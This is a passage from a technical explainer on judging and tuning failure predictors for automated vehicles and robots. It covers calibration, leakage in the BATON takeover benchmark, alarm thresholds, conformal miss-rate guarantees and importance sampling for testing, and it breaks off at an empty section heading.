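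Random guessing gives a precision equal to the base rate at every level of recall, so the area under a precision-recall curve means little without the base rate, which depends on how the researchers chose their data. In BATON's main test, 12 per cent of the samples come just before a takeover, because the benchmark keeps a sample every half second before takeovers but at most one every two seconds from safe driving. The full benchmark has about 89 hours of assisted driving and 1,793 takeovers. The last three seconds before each takeover add up to 1.5 hours, or 1.7 per cent of the total. A predictor with 50 per cent precision at BATON's base rate would have only about 11 per cent precision if the base rate were 1.7 per cent.

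### Counting events and measuring lead time

Counting samples also overstates the amount of evidence. With a sample every half second and a three-second horizon, each takeover yields up to six samples, so a predictor that detects one obvious takeover can be credited six times. Wang and colleagues therefore also count events. They score each takeover by its highest-scoring sample, divide the remaining time into three-second bins, and score each bin the same way. They then raise the threshold until the number of bins with a false alarm falls to a chosen hourly limit, and report the share of takeovers that still score above the threshold.

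Engineers should score safe bins by the same rule as events. Suppose a program flags one second in five at random. It has a 79 per cent chance of flagging at least one of the seven seconds before a crash, so its event-level recall would be 79 per cent even though it cannot predict crashes. Applying the same rule to safe seven-second bins reveals the problem, because 79 per cent of those also contain a warning.

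Lead time has a similar weakness. Suppose a predictor warns briefly 6 seconds before a collision, stops, and warns again from 1.5 seconds before the collision until impact. Its first lead time, counted from the earliest warning, is 6 seconds. Its sustained lead time, counted from when the warning comes on and stays on, is 1.5 seconds. A car that starts a full stop at the first warning and does not cancel it can use the 6 seconds. If the car brakes only while the warning is on, the sustained lead time is the better guide, and 1.5 seconds is too short to stop from 25 m/s even with hard automatic braking. A noisy predictor also tends to have a long first lead time, because it is often already warning by chance.

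In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) predict lane changes up to six seconds ahead and measure how often the prediction flips and whether it holds once made. Their method carries the probabilities from one video frame to the next and updates them with each new observation, which reduces sudden changes.

The most useful figure is the share of all events with a warning early enough for the response, because a median lead time does not show how many events had late warnings or none. A later warning counts as a miss. The engineer also has to decide how to count a warning that comes slightly too early. BATON's samples leave out the period between three and five seconds before a takeover, so a warning in that period counts neither as a hit nor as a false alarm.

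Some missed events are never counted. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that a dangerous situation may end well by luck without either the car or its driver recognising the danger. If the predictor also gave no warning, the log looks like ordinary driving, and the measured recall is too high.

### Calibration in the high-risk range

The usual summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, groups moments with similar predictions, measures the gap between predicted and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For rare events, almost every moment falls into the group with the lowest predicted risk, so the other groups carry little weight. Suppose a predictor is exactly right about 99,000 safe moments and gives 1,000 others a criticality of 0.5, but only 50 of those lead to the event. The predictor overstates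 the risk tenfold in the only moments when it would warn, but its expected calibration error is just 0.01 × 0.45, or 0.0045. For comparison, a driving predictor that Kılınç and colleagues cite had an error of 0.038 after correction.

Engineers should therefore check calibration separately for predictions above the warning threshold. A quick test is to compare the precision of the warnings with the threshold. If a predictor is calibrated, its precision equals the average probability it predicted when it warned, so precision can't be lower than the threshold. A precision of 0.8 per cent would mean that the lander's classifier either warns at a very low probability or greatly overstates the risk.

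Kılınç and colleagues compare several ways to correct probabilities after training, using data held back for the purpose. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with a series of rising steps, each set to the observed frequency of the event, so moments keep their order of risk apart from ties. Beta calibration fits a smooth curve with only three adjustable numbers:

corrected probability = σ(a log p + b log(1 − p) + c)

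Here p is the original probability, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. When there are few events, the smooth curve is less likely to fit noise, but it can be wrong at the top of the range if its shape doesn't suit the data.

Another method, Venn-ABERS, gives an interval that is wider when there is less evidence. It calculates the isotonic correction twice, once as if the new moment were safe and once as if it were critical. If the top step contains four moments and three were critical, the interval runs from 3/5 to 4/5. With 300 critical moments out of 400, it narrows to about 0.748 to 0.751. The method's formal guarantee requires independent examples, but Kılınç and colleagues point out that consecutive video frames are not independent. Four hundred frames from three crashes would give a narrow interval but contain little more information than three crashes.

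Failures should also be as frequent in the held-back data as in real operation. Training on balanced data inflates the predicted probability of failure, and a balanced test set would not reveal this.

### Takeover prediction in BATON

BATON shows how strongly a result can depend on label leakage, in which the inputs reveal the answer. Volunteers recorded their everyday drives with a comma.ai windscreen device, which logged the road, the driver, the radar and the car's controls. The benchmark covers 162.1 hours, 150 drivers and 1,793 takeovers. In 96 per cent of the switches into or out of assisted driving, comma.ai's openpilot software steered while the car's own cruise control managed the speed. The driver had to supervise throughout.

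In the main test, a program receives five seconds of data and predicts whether a takeover will occur in the next three seconds. None of the test drivers appear in the training data. Wang and colleagues tested XGBoost with progressively fewer inputs.

| What XGBoost received | Area under precision-recall curve | Base rate | Area divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.520 | 0.120 | 4.3 |
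| No signals from the automation's control system | 0.478 | 0.120 | 4.0 |
| Also no pedal or steering inputs from the driver, and no data from the last second before the driver acts | 0.056 | 0.035 | 1.6 |

The signals removed in the second row include the flags that record whether the automation is on, which define the label. Wang and colleagues call this version detection, because the program can still receive the driver's first touch of the brake or wheel. They call the version in the last row anticipation. Many samples close to the takeover drop out of that version, which lowers its base rate and explains part of the fall from 0.478 to 0.056. But even relative to the base rate, most of the advantage over guessing disappeared. When they counted events instead of samples, the area fell from 0.385 to 0.026.

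The table below gives the share of takeovers that XGBoost caught at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. Some versions also used the driver's posture, recorded by a cabin camera.

| Test | 0.5 false alarms per hour | 1 per hour | 2 per hour | 1 per hour, with at least 2 s lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 26.7% | 28.1% | 29.5% | 24.0% |
| Detection, with posture | 26.7% | 27.7% | 32.3% | 21.7% |
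| Anticipation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anticipation, with posture | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

At one false alarm per hour, detection caught 28 per cent of takeovers and anticipation caught at most 2 per cent. The median lead time for detection was three seconds, which was also the test's horizon, so earlier warnings could not count as correct.

The test set had 217 takeovers in 16.1 hours, and one false alarm per hour is a strict limit for such a common event. At that limit, the detector gave about 61 correct warnings and 16 false ones, a precision of almost 80 per cent. Allowing twice as many false alarms caught only three more takeovers without posture data and about ten more with it. The real false-alarm rate may be higher than stated, because the benchmark leaves out part of the safe driving and the 16.1 hours seem to include driving without automation.

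The anticipation test included only 92 takeovers, and the best version caught two of them. With so few takeovers, the true recall could be as high as 8 per cent. The test seems to have excluded the other 125 because the driver first touched a pedal or the wheel more than about two seconds before the takeover, so no sample ended early enough. The test therefore covers the more sudden takeovers, which may be harder to predict.

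Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to missing information rather than weak models. They gave other models up to 60 seconds of history, video from both cameras, and help in training from a model that could use the driver's inputs. The scores stayed between 0.033 and 0.070, although some of the same tools worked well for detection. They suggest adding eye tracking or physiological sensors. A shortage of examples could also explain the results, since the benchmark contains only about 730 takeovers that meet the conditions for anticipation. The existing data also contain some of the information, since anticipation scored 0.075 to 0.102 on the drivers used to tune the models, against a base rate of 0.039, though tuning probably inflated those scores somewhat.

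### The comparison with openpilot

The driving model in openpilot predicts the probability that the system will disengage. Wang and colleagues recovered these predictions from the original logs of 26 drives, five of them in the test set. In the detection test, openpilot's predictor scored 0.293 on samples and 0.101 on events, while XGBoost scored 0.771 and 0.732 on the same data. The base rate for samples was 0.122.

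Wang and colleagues conclude that a predictor in everyday use leaves most of the task unsolved. The comparison is too small and uneven to support much more than that. The five drives contain 30 takeovers, which were unusually easy for XGBoost: it did far better on them than on the full test set. XGBoost had also trained on exactly this label and received the driver's pedal and steering signals. The comparison therefore does not show that XGBoost would warn of danger sooner. Only three of the takeovers qualified for the anticipation test, too few to compare the two predictors.

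### The danger or the response to it

The general test for leakage is whether the inputs contain signs of the danger itself, such as a lorry stopping ahead, or of somebody's response to it, such as the driver braking. A predictor that relies on the driver's braking can score very well but gives the driver no new information. It may still be useful, and Wang and colleagues suggest that early detection could help to smooth the transfer of control.

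A driver's response can come only a fraction of a second before the label. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers by 364 drivers. When a takeover involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of cases, and the median lead was 0.08 seconds. BATON's models use 50 readings a second, so about four readings would fall between the driver's first action and the disengagement.

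To check for leakage, a developer can identify the response that ends the automation in the log, find its first sign, and remove all data from that moment on. Removing only the pedal signal is not enough, because the car's deceleration still shows that someone is braking, and a cabin camera may show a hand moving to the wheel. If the score drops sharply after these cuts, the predictor was mostly detecting the response.

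BMW's predictor raises the same question, because the motion network in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* relies on sudden braking or swerving. Such a movement is a real symptom if the automation caused it, but leakage if the test driver caused it while taking over. This objection applies much less to the predictions made seven seconds ahead, because few drivers would start to intervene that early.

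Some information about approaching danger seems to be available before the driver responds. Wang and Zhou examined 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead, and 308 of them ended in a takeover within three seconds. Without pedal or steering signals, their model reached a ROC area of 0.756. The area rose to 0.765 when they added a measure of how much faster the gap was closing, relative to its length, than it would have with typical human braking.

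That result includes some leakage, because drivers could start braking during an episode and change the motion that the model used. Wang and Zhou also tested the first touch of a pedal as the event instead of the disengagement. A closing rate above the human standard still raised the odds of a takeover by about as much, so leakage probably does not explain that link. But it is unclear how much of the ROC area would remain without leakage. Wang and Zhou say that measuring false alarms per hour would require continuous driving data, which their selected episodes do not provide.

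### Human decisions and system failures

BATON is weak evidence that failures are unpredictable. Drivers started 92.5 per cent of its takeovers, so the benchmark mostly tests the prediction of human decisions. A driver who takes over to leave the motorway may have decided to do so before the trip began, and no sensor designed to detect danger would reveal that decision. Wang and Zhou's data support this interpretation, since 60 per cent of their 16,446 takeovers involved turns, lane changes, or stops at places such as traffic lights.

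However, the 92.5 per cent can include takeovers prompted by a failure, because Wang and colleagues count a takeover as driver-initiated if the driver used a pedal or the wheel in the three seconds before it. A driver who brakes because the automation has failed to react to a stopped lorry is counted, and one who responds to an alert from the car could be too. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the recorded signals about that vehicle were missing, late or inconsistent with the video.

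Test fleets have a different mix. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites studies in which people started about half of Waymo's disengagements between 2014 and 2016 and a quarter of those in a later Californian sample, where system problems caused 89 per cent. BMW's takeovers also came from a test fleet, so BATON's low anticipation scores do not contradict Kuhn's results. The two projects may have predicted quite different events under the same name.

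Separating the events requires knowing why each driver took over. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes an earlier study that sorted 739 takeovers into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive ones. That study had no record of the drivers' reasons, so it could only group the takeovers by what they looked like. An overall score can also hide large differences between types of takeover, as BATON's breakdown by which part of the automation switched off shows. In the detection test, the event-level area was 0.72 when only the steering assistance ended and 0.05 when steering and speed control ended together. Wang and colleagues regard these full disengagements as the most relevant to safety.

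A fairer test of failure prediction would apply BATON's anticipation rules only to takeovers in which the automation had made a mistake, but the current test set is too small to divide further. Wang and colleagues estimate that they would need 500 to 550 hours of driving to get about 300 takeovers for the anticipation test, and only some of those would be dangerous.

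## Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more critical events but also raises more false alarms, and catching the last few events usually adds the most false alarms per event. *TRIM* (2026) reports false alarm rates for a program that monitors a self-driving car's object detector. The program's best version raised false alarms on 24 per cent of safe frames at a recall of 50 per cent, 64 per cent at a recall of 90 per cent, and 76 per cent at a recall of 95 per cent. At a recall of 99 per cent, every version flagged more than 91 per cent of safe frames.

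A developer can choose the threshold to minimize expected loss or to limit the miss rate, which is the share of events without a warning. Minimizing expected loss works if the predicted probabilities are calibrated and the harm from an event and the loss from responding to an alarm can be valued on the same scale. Limiting the miss rate suits a predictor that gives only a score, or a safety requirement that sets a maximum miss rate.

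### Weighing the harm against the response

Let p be the predicted probability of the event, e the chance that the response averts the harm, M the cost of the harm and F the cost of responding. The machine should respond when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

p × e × M > F

The threshold is therefore F / (e × M). Suppose the response averts the harm in 80 per cent of cases (e = 0.8). If the response is a slight slowdown, the harm might be 10,000 times as bad as the response, and the machine should respond when the probability of harm reaches 0.0125 per cent, or one in 8,000. If the response is a full stop in traffic, the harm might be only 100 times as bad, and the threshold rises to 1.25 per cent, or one in 80.

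The lunar lander classifier's precision of about 0.8 per cent lies between these two thresholds. A predictor with a precision below 1 per cent may therefore justify slowing down but not stopping. Precision is an average over all warnings, so for a few of them the probability of failure may still be high enough to justify a stop.

Earthquake warning has the same problem, and Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, measure how much of the cost of damage a warning system saves. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, a review, restates their formula:

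share of cost saved = (1 − (f + 1) / r) / (m + 1)

Here f is the number of false alarms per correct warning, m is the number of misses per correct warning, and r is the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting, which corresponds to e × M / F. For the lander's classifier, f is about 119 and m is about 0.008. If r is 8,000, responding to every warning would save 98 per cent of the preventable cost. If r is 80, the saving is −50 per cent, which means that responding to every warning would cost 50 per cent more than ignoring them all.

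*Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, shows how to infer from a person's threshold how much worse they consider a missed case than a false alarm. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20 per cent risk of prostate cancer but not at a lower one, he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a developer who keeps the common default threshold of 50 per cent treats a missed crash as no worse than an unnecessary response.

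Minson and colleagues tested the default threshold, which triggers an alert when damaging shaking is more likely than not, on a simulated earthquake warning system. This ideal system had immediate, exact data on every earthquake's size and location but, like any real system, could not predict the exact shaking at a given place. For very strong shaking, 63 per cent of the outcomes were missed alerts and only 25 per cent were correct alerts, excluding the many earthquakes that needed no alert and got none. Most misses came from smaller or more distant earthquakes, which were very numerous and a few of which shook the ground much harder than expected. Users who can tolerate false alerts do better with a much lower threshold.

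### Estimating the costs and the chance of success

A simulator can provide an estimate of e. *Dual Stress* (2026) re-ran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which prevented 82 of them. This gives an e of about 0.96 (confidence interval 0.90 to 0.99). *Dual Stress* has not yet compared this with equally hard braking at times without an alarm, so it is unclear how much the timing of the alarm contributed. The estimate also applies only to full braking, and slowing slightly would probably prevent fewer collisions.

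F should include any danger that the response creates. If one stop in 10,000 causes a crash as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, F is at least M / 10,000. With e at 0.8, the threshold for stopping is then at least 0.0125 per cent, even if the delay adds nothing to F. F applies to each response rather than each flagged moment, so a car that slows down once for fifty consecutive warnings incurs F once.

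Errors in p directly affect the decision. If training weights critical samples 10,000 times as heavily as safe ones, an output of 1.25 per cent means a real probability of only about one in 790,000, so a car that stopped at that output would stop far too often. A developer who cannot correct the probabilities can instead try many thresholds on a long recording of ordinary operation, add up the losses from the responses and the remaining harm for each, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The recording must contain enough failures to distinguish between the thresholds.

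### Setting a miss rate with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold by ranking past cases. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use it to limit the share of unsafe situations that occur without a warning. Their driving system predicts where other road users will go and scores each situation by the predicted distance to the nearest one, so a high score means that the situation looks safe. Leaving aside ties, the method works as follows:

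1. Collect recorded situations that turned out to be unsafe, each from a different drive.
2. Score each one using only the prediction made at the time.
3. Sort the scores and find the unsafe case that looked safest.
4. Use its score as the threshold, and warn whenever a new situation scores the same or lower.

Suppose a developer has 30 unsafe cases, and the safest-looking one has a predicted distance of 14 metres. The system then warns whenever the predicted distance is 14 metres or less. It misses a new unsafe case only if that case looks safer than all 30 old ones. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, each of the 31 has the same chance of looking safest, so the miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2 per cent. With 25 old cases it is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent.

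With more cases, the developer can afford to leave out the most deceptive ones. If the threshold is the k-th safest-looking of N unsafe cases, then:

miss rate = k / (N + 1)

With 59 cases, setting the threshold at the third safest-looking one gives a miss rate of 5 per cent. This threshold warns less readily than one set at the safest-looking case, so it will usually raise fewer false alarms.

The method uses only unsafe cases, so its guarantee holds even if the developer deliberately collects far more unsafe situations than occur in normal driving. The guarantee also holds if the predictor is uncalibrated or inaccurate. But with too few unsafe cases, a low miss rate requires many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a system uses only the ranking of the scores, its false-alarm rate per safe case must be at least 1 − (N + 1) × the promised miss rate, where N is the number of unsafe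 cases. With ten unsafe cases and a promised miss rate of 5 per cent, the system has to raise false alarms in at least 45 per cent of safe cases.

### Luo and colleagues' driving and grasping results

Luo and colleagues tested the method on two sets of recorded driving, nuScenes and one from Lyft. They took one road user's path from each scene, because paths from the same scene are related. They set the threshold using about 50 to 70 unsafe cases, and the average miss rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the guaranteed limit. On nuScenes, the system raised false alarms in well under 1 per cent of safe cases.

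That false-alarm rate is much lower than those of most driving predictors, but the task was easier. "Unsafe" meant that another road user came within a set distance, weighted by direction, not that a crash followed. Unsafe cases also seem to have been common, since the 50 to 70 of them would have made up about half to two thirds of the 105 scenes used to choose the threshold.

In a second test, on simulated objects, a neural network estimated the probability that a robot's grasp would succeed. With the permitted miss rate set at 5 per cent, the system missed 5 per cent of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11 per cent of the successful ones. Raising the permitted miss rate to 10 per cent cut the false alarms to 4 per cent.

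Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised alarms on 90 to 95 per cent of successful grasps. A guaranteed miss rate is therefore no evidence that a predictor can distinguish danger from safety, and a developer also has to report the false-alarm rate.

### Learning from a person who stops the robot

A person can sometimes recognise unsafe behaviour that nobody can define with a formula. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, have a person watch simulated flights of a small drone and stop any that look unsafe. The method stores the drone's state at each stop and warns when a new state is too similar to a stored one. A refined version also uses the new state's similarity to states from safe flights.

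To set the similarity threshold, the method measures the distance from each stored stop to its nearest neighbour among the others. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these N distances, where k is (N + 1) × (1 − permitted miss rate), rounded up. With 25 stops and a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, k is 21.

The method has only N distances to choose from, so the smallest miss rate it can enforce is 1 / (N + 1), as with Luo and colleagues' method. With 25 stops, that is 3.8 per cent. Its advantage over many other methods is that it can use the same stops to train the classifier and set the threshold. If a developer had to keep back ten of the 25 stops for the threshold, the smallest enforceable miss rate would rise to 1/11, or 9.1 per cent.

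Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that did not know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52 per cent of its demonstration flights. They gave the method data from 25 crashes and set the permitted miss rate at 20 per cent. None of the 50 test flights with the warning system ended in a collision. In another test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45. The researchers gave the method 30 of these stops, selected at random, and repeated this 20 times. The average miss rate again stayed below the permitted level.

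The guarantee limits the rate of missed warnings, but a crash can still follow a warning. In one demonstration with a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, a backup controller took over after each warning, and collisions fell from 52 to 14 per cent of 50 flights. Missed warnings should lead to collisions on only about 5 per cent of flights (0.10 × 52), so the backup probably failed after some of the warnings. In larger tests, the collision rate came closer to that figure.

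A warning also satisfies the guarantee if it arrives at the moment when the person would have stopped the drone, which may leave no time to respond. To fix this, Feldman and colleagues suggest storing the state from several steps before the failure. If a response takes two seconds, the developer can store the state from two seconds before each crash, and the guarantee then applies to warnings that come early enough.

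### What a guaranteed miss rate leaves out

The guarantee is an average over unsafe cases, so a system could miss 2 per cent of those in dry weather and 32 per cent of those in rain. If a tenth of the unsafe cases happen in rain, the overall miss rate is still 5 per cent. Luo and colleagues list separate guarantees for conditions such as rain as future work, and each guarantee would need its own set of unsafe cases.

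It is also an average over the sets of cases that a developer might have collected. A set of 30 may happen to contain no deceptive cases, which makes the threshold too lenient. If the cases are independent, a threshold set by the safest-looking of 30 has a 21 per cent chance (0.95³⁰) of missing more than 5 per cent of future unsafe cases. With 59 cases the chance falls to just under 5 per cent, so a developer needs about 59 unsafe cases to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below 5 per cent for one actual system.

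The old and new cases must also be exchangeable, and any later change in weather, software or traffic can break this condition. Feldman and colleagues collected crashes only from flights that started on one side of a room, and the miss rate rose sharply when the drone started from the other side.

Missed warnings may cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely be in more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. If fog makes the predictor fail, it may fail in every car in the city on the same morning, even though its average miss rate over the year is as promised.

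They consider this unlikely in practice, because the miss rate varied little between random divisions of the Lyft data. Their figures support this only weakly. At a permitted miss rate of 4 per cent, the variance was 0.0019, so the miss rate typically deviated by more than 4 percentage points. Much of this variation may come from the small number of unsafe cases. The test also used only one path per scene and shuffled the scenes, which removes most of the clustering that a fleet would encounter.

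Finally, the guarantee does not limit false alarms. Some robot monitors use conformal prediction to limit false alarms instead of misses, so their claims are easy to misread. Römer and colleagues and *SAFE* set their thresholds from successful runs, so their guarantees limit the share of successful runs with a false alarm, but not the share of failures missed. A developer can fix either rate, but the quality of the predictor then determines the other. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) set a limit of one false alarm every two minutes of driving, and its best monitor detected between 34 and 54 per cent of collision episodes. With one false alarm every 30 seconds, it detected between 71 and 84 per cent.

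### Filtering over time

The cost rule compares responding now with not responding at all, but a monitor can often wait for another reading. Waiting helps because many false alarms last only a moment.

The simplest filter waits for several flags in a row. If it requires κ flags, it delays the alarm by at least:

added delay = (κ − 1) × time between decisions

*Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) uses this rule for industrial alarms and notes that a longer wait reduces false alarms but delays detection. Waiting can also cause the alarm to miss real events. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, test a monitor that checks whether a car's planned path matches the manoeuvre its driving model described in words. Requiring two flags in a row raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60, and requiring three cut recall to 0.44. With a decision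 every tenth of a second, the added delay was only 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The main drawback was that many real mismatches did not trigger enough consecutive flags.

Another filter, called hysteresis, uses two thresholds. The alarm comes on when the risk rises above the higher one and goes off only when the risk falls below the lower one, so small fluctuations don't keep switching it on and off. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this filter in a driving monitor that learns social rules, such as stopping for a school bus, from a vision-language model. In a test on 30 minutes of simulated normal driving, in which every alarm was false, the filter cut the share of flagged frames from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent. This reduced the total time under alarm from about two and a half minutes to about 18 seconds, but the paper does not report the number of separate alarms.

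They also do not report how much delay the filter added, but it probably added some. If alarms still started at the old threshold and only lasted longer, the filter would have flagged at least as many frames as before. It flagged far fewer, so the risk must now pass a higher threshold to start an alarm. The delay is the time the risk takes to rise from the old threshold to the new one, which could be almost nothing when a hazard appears suddenly and much longer when it develops slowly.

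The monitor still gave an average lead time of about 2.5 seconds in simulated hazards, ranging from 1.5 seconds for emergency vehicles to 3.3 for construction zones. Cheng and colleagues measured lead time up to the start of the hazard, such as an emergency vehicle coming into view within 30 metres, so any collision would have come later. To find how much the filter shortens the lead time, a developer would have to run the same hazards with and without it.

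A monitor can also accumulate evidence over a whole run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a learned safety condition and limits the chance of any false alarm during the run, however often the monitor checks. The monitor can start with a high threshold and lower it steadily during the run, which avoids unnecessary early alarms but delays detection of problems that start early.

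Developers who use both a filter and conformal prediction should design the filter first. They should then run each recorded failure through the complete filter, take the highest risk the filter outputs while there is still time to respond, and use these values to set the threshold. The guarantee then covers the alarm that the machine will act on. If they instead set the threshold on the unfiltered score and then require two flags in a row, the filter will suppress some of the warnings that the guarantee relied on.

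### Graded alarms

A machine with several possible responses needs a threshold for each. The cost rule compares a response with doing nothing, but if a milder response is available, the more disruptive one has to add enough benefit over it to justify the extra disruption.

Suppose slowing down carries a loss of 1 unit, stopping a loss of 100 and a collision a loss of 10,000. Suppose also that slowing down prevents 80 per cent of collisions and stopping prevents 96 per cent. The table gives the expected total loss for each choice, including losses from the collisions that still happen.

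| Probability of a collision | Do nothing | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.2 | 100 |
| 2% | 200 | 41 | 108 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 201 | 140 |

At 2 per cent, stopping is better than doing nothing, but slowing down is better still. The threshold for moving from a milder response to a stronger one is:

p = (extra cost of the stronger response) / (extra share of harm averted × M)

In this example, the threshold for stopping is 99 / (0.16 × 10,000), or 6.2 per cent. Without the option of slowing down, it would be 1.04 per cent. Adding a milder response therefore reduces full stops and makes early warnings more useful. The car can slow down at the first alarm and use the extra time to find out whether it needs to stop.

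Feldman and colleagues' method also produces a p-value, a graded score that rises as the drone's state becomes more similar to earlier unsafe ones. An operator can use it to see that a flight is getting worse before the alarm sounds. A p-value of 0.3 means that the system would stop flagging the state if the permitted miss rate were above about 30 per cent, not that there is a 30 per cent chance of a crash. A developer can therefore set several alarm levels on this scale, each with its own miss rate, but cannot use the p-value in place of p in the cost rule.

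## Using predicted criticality to direct testing before release

A predictor that raises too many false alarms to use on the road can still save engineers a lot of work in a simulator. Only about one in 120 of the lunar lander classifier's warnings was correct, but engineers who started tests from the states it flagged would see crashes about 100 times as often as if they had picked states at random.

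Engineers may test a system to find failures and fix them, or to estimate how often it will fail in service. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) calls these tasks failure search and risk estimation. It used a learned predictor of failure to choose the starting conditions for tests, which cut the number of runs needed to find failures by factors of 198 and 3,100 in two comparisons.

Finding failures quickly does not show how common they are. If an engineer stages 1,000 dangerous cut-ins and the car crashes in 100 of them, the 10 per cent crash rate mostly reflects the engineer's choice of tests. To estimate the crash rate in service, the engineer has to correct for that choice.

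### Importance sampling step by step

Importance sampling makes this correction. Let P(x) be the share of ordinary trips that contain scenario x, and q(x) the share of tests that contain it. The engineer then proceeds as follows:

1. Use the predictor to choose q, so that scenarios with high predicted criticality come up more often than in ordinary traffic.
2. Draw n scenarios from q, run them and record the failures.
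3. Give each failure the weight w(x) = P(x) / q(x).
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by n, the number of all tests.

If a close cut-in occurs in 1 in 10,000 trips but 1 in 10 tests, it is 1,000 times more common in testing than in real trips, so each failure in a cut-in test counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The correction works because q cancels out. On average, scenario x adds this much to the estimate per test:

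q(x) × P(failure | x) × P(x) / q(x) = P(x) × P(failure | x)

The right-hand side is the scenario's real contribution to the failure rate. The predictor does not need to be calibrated, because the engineer chose q and knows it exactly. A poor predictor wastes tests, but the estimate is still correct on average if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can occur and cause a failure.

Suppose the true failure rate p is one in a million, and the engineer wants a relative standard error of 20 per cent. With random tests:

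relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

This requires about 25 million tests, which would produce about 25 failures. Now suppose the sampler produces failures in 10 per cent of tests, all with the same weight. That weight must be 0.000001 / 0.1, or 0.00001, and the number of tests falls to:

n = (1 / 0.1 − 1) / 0.2² = 225

In practice, the weights differ because the sampler favours some failures more than others. If f is the share of tests that fail and c is the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their mean, the general formula is:

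n = ((1 + c²) / f − 1) / (relative standard error)²

With c = 3, the engineer needs 2,475 tests instead of 225. That is still about 10,000 times fewer than with random testing.

### When the predictor has a blind spot

The estimate goes wrong if the predictor gives almost no probability to one type of failure. Suppose the system fails once per million trips, with 60% of failures caused by cut-ins, which the predictor rates as dangerous, and 40% by lorries stalled just after a bend, which it rates as safe. The sampler produces a cut-in crash in one test in 10, but a stalled-lorry crash in only one test in 10 billion.

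After 225 tests, the engineer will almost certainly have seen only cut-in crashes. The estimated crash rate will be about 0.6 per million, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.84. This interval looks fairly narrow, but it excludes the true rate of 1 per million.

A stalled-lorry crash has about a one in 44 million chance of appearing. If one did, its weight of 4,000 would push the estimate to almost 18 failures per trip, which is impossible. The method is correct on average only because such overestimates would balance the many estimates that are too low.

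Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that an estimate of the failure rate can be far too low even when its measured error looks reasonable. In their example, a single quantity follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if it is too high or too low. Suppose the limits are 4 and −3, and the engineer centres the tests on 4. Nearly all the real failures lie below −3, but the tests almost never sample that region. The estimate settles at about 0.003 per cent, while the true failure rate is 0.14 per cent, about 44 times the estimate.

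The standard remedy is to mix in ordinary scenarios. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, shows that this limits the weights. If a share λ of the tests comes from ordinary traffic, then:

mixed q(x) = λ × P(x) + (1 − λ) × q(x)

w(x) ≤ 1 / λ

If 10 per cent of the test scenarios are ordinary ones, no failure can have a weight above 10. This rules out infinite variance, the worst outcome that Owen (2018) warns of in *Monte Carlo*.

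However, the mixture still needs many tests to find the missing crashes. Only about 22 of the 225 tests would be ordinary trips, and a stalled-lorry crash would appear only once in about 25 million tests. If an engineer sees no unexpected failures in m independent ordinary trips, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of such failures is about 3/m, so ruling out a hidden rate of 0.4 per million takes about 7.5 million ordinary trips.

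A less demanding precaution is to reserve some tests for every known type of scenario, however safe the predictor rates it. Suppose one trip in 10,000 meets a stalled lorry after a bend, and the car hits it in 0.4 per cent of those cases. If the engineer reserves 5 per cent of tests for this scenario, a crash will appear about once in 5,000 tests. This only helps with types of scenario that somebody has listed.

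Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit instead. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the dangerous cases, even if it includes some safe ones, and estimate how often a case falls inside it. A weak classifier then makes the estimate too high rather than too low. Their guarantee requires that increasing any input can never make a dangerous case safe. This may be true of the closing speed of a car cutting in, but not of steering, where an error in either direction can be dangerous. The example with limits at 4 and −3 also fails this requirement.

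### Training traffic to test the car

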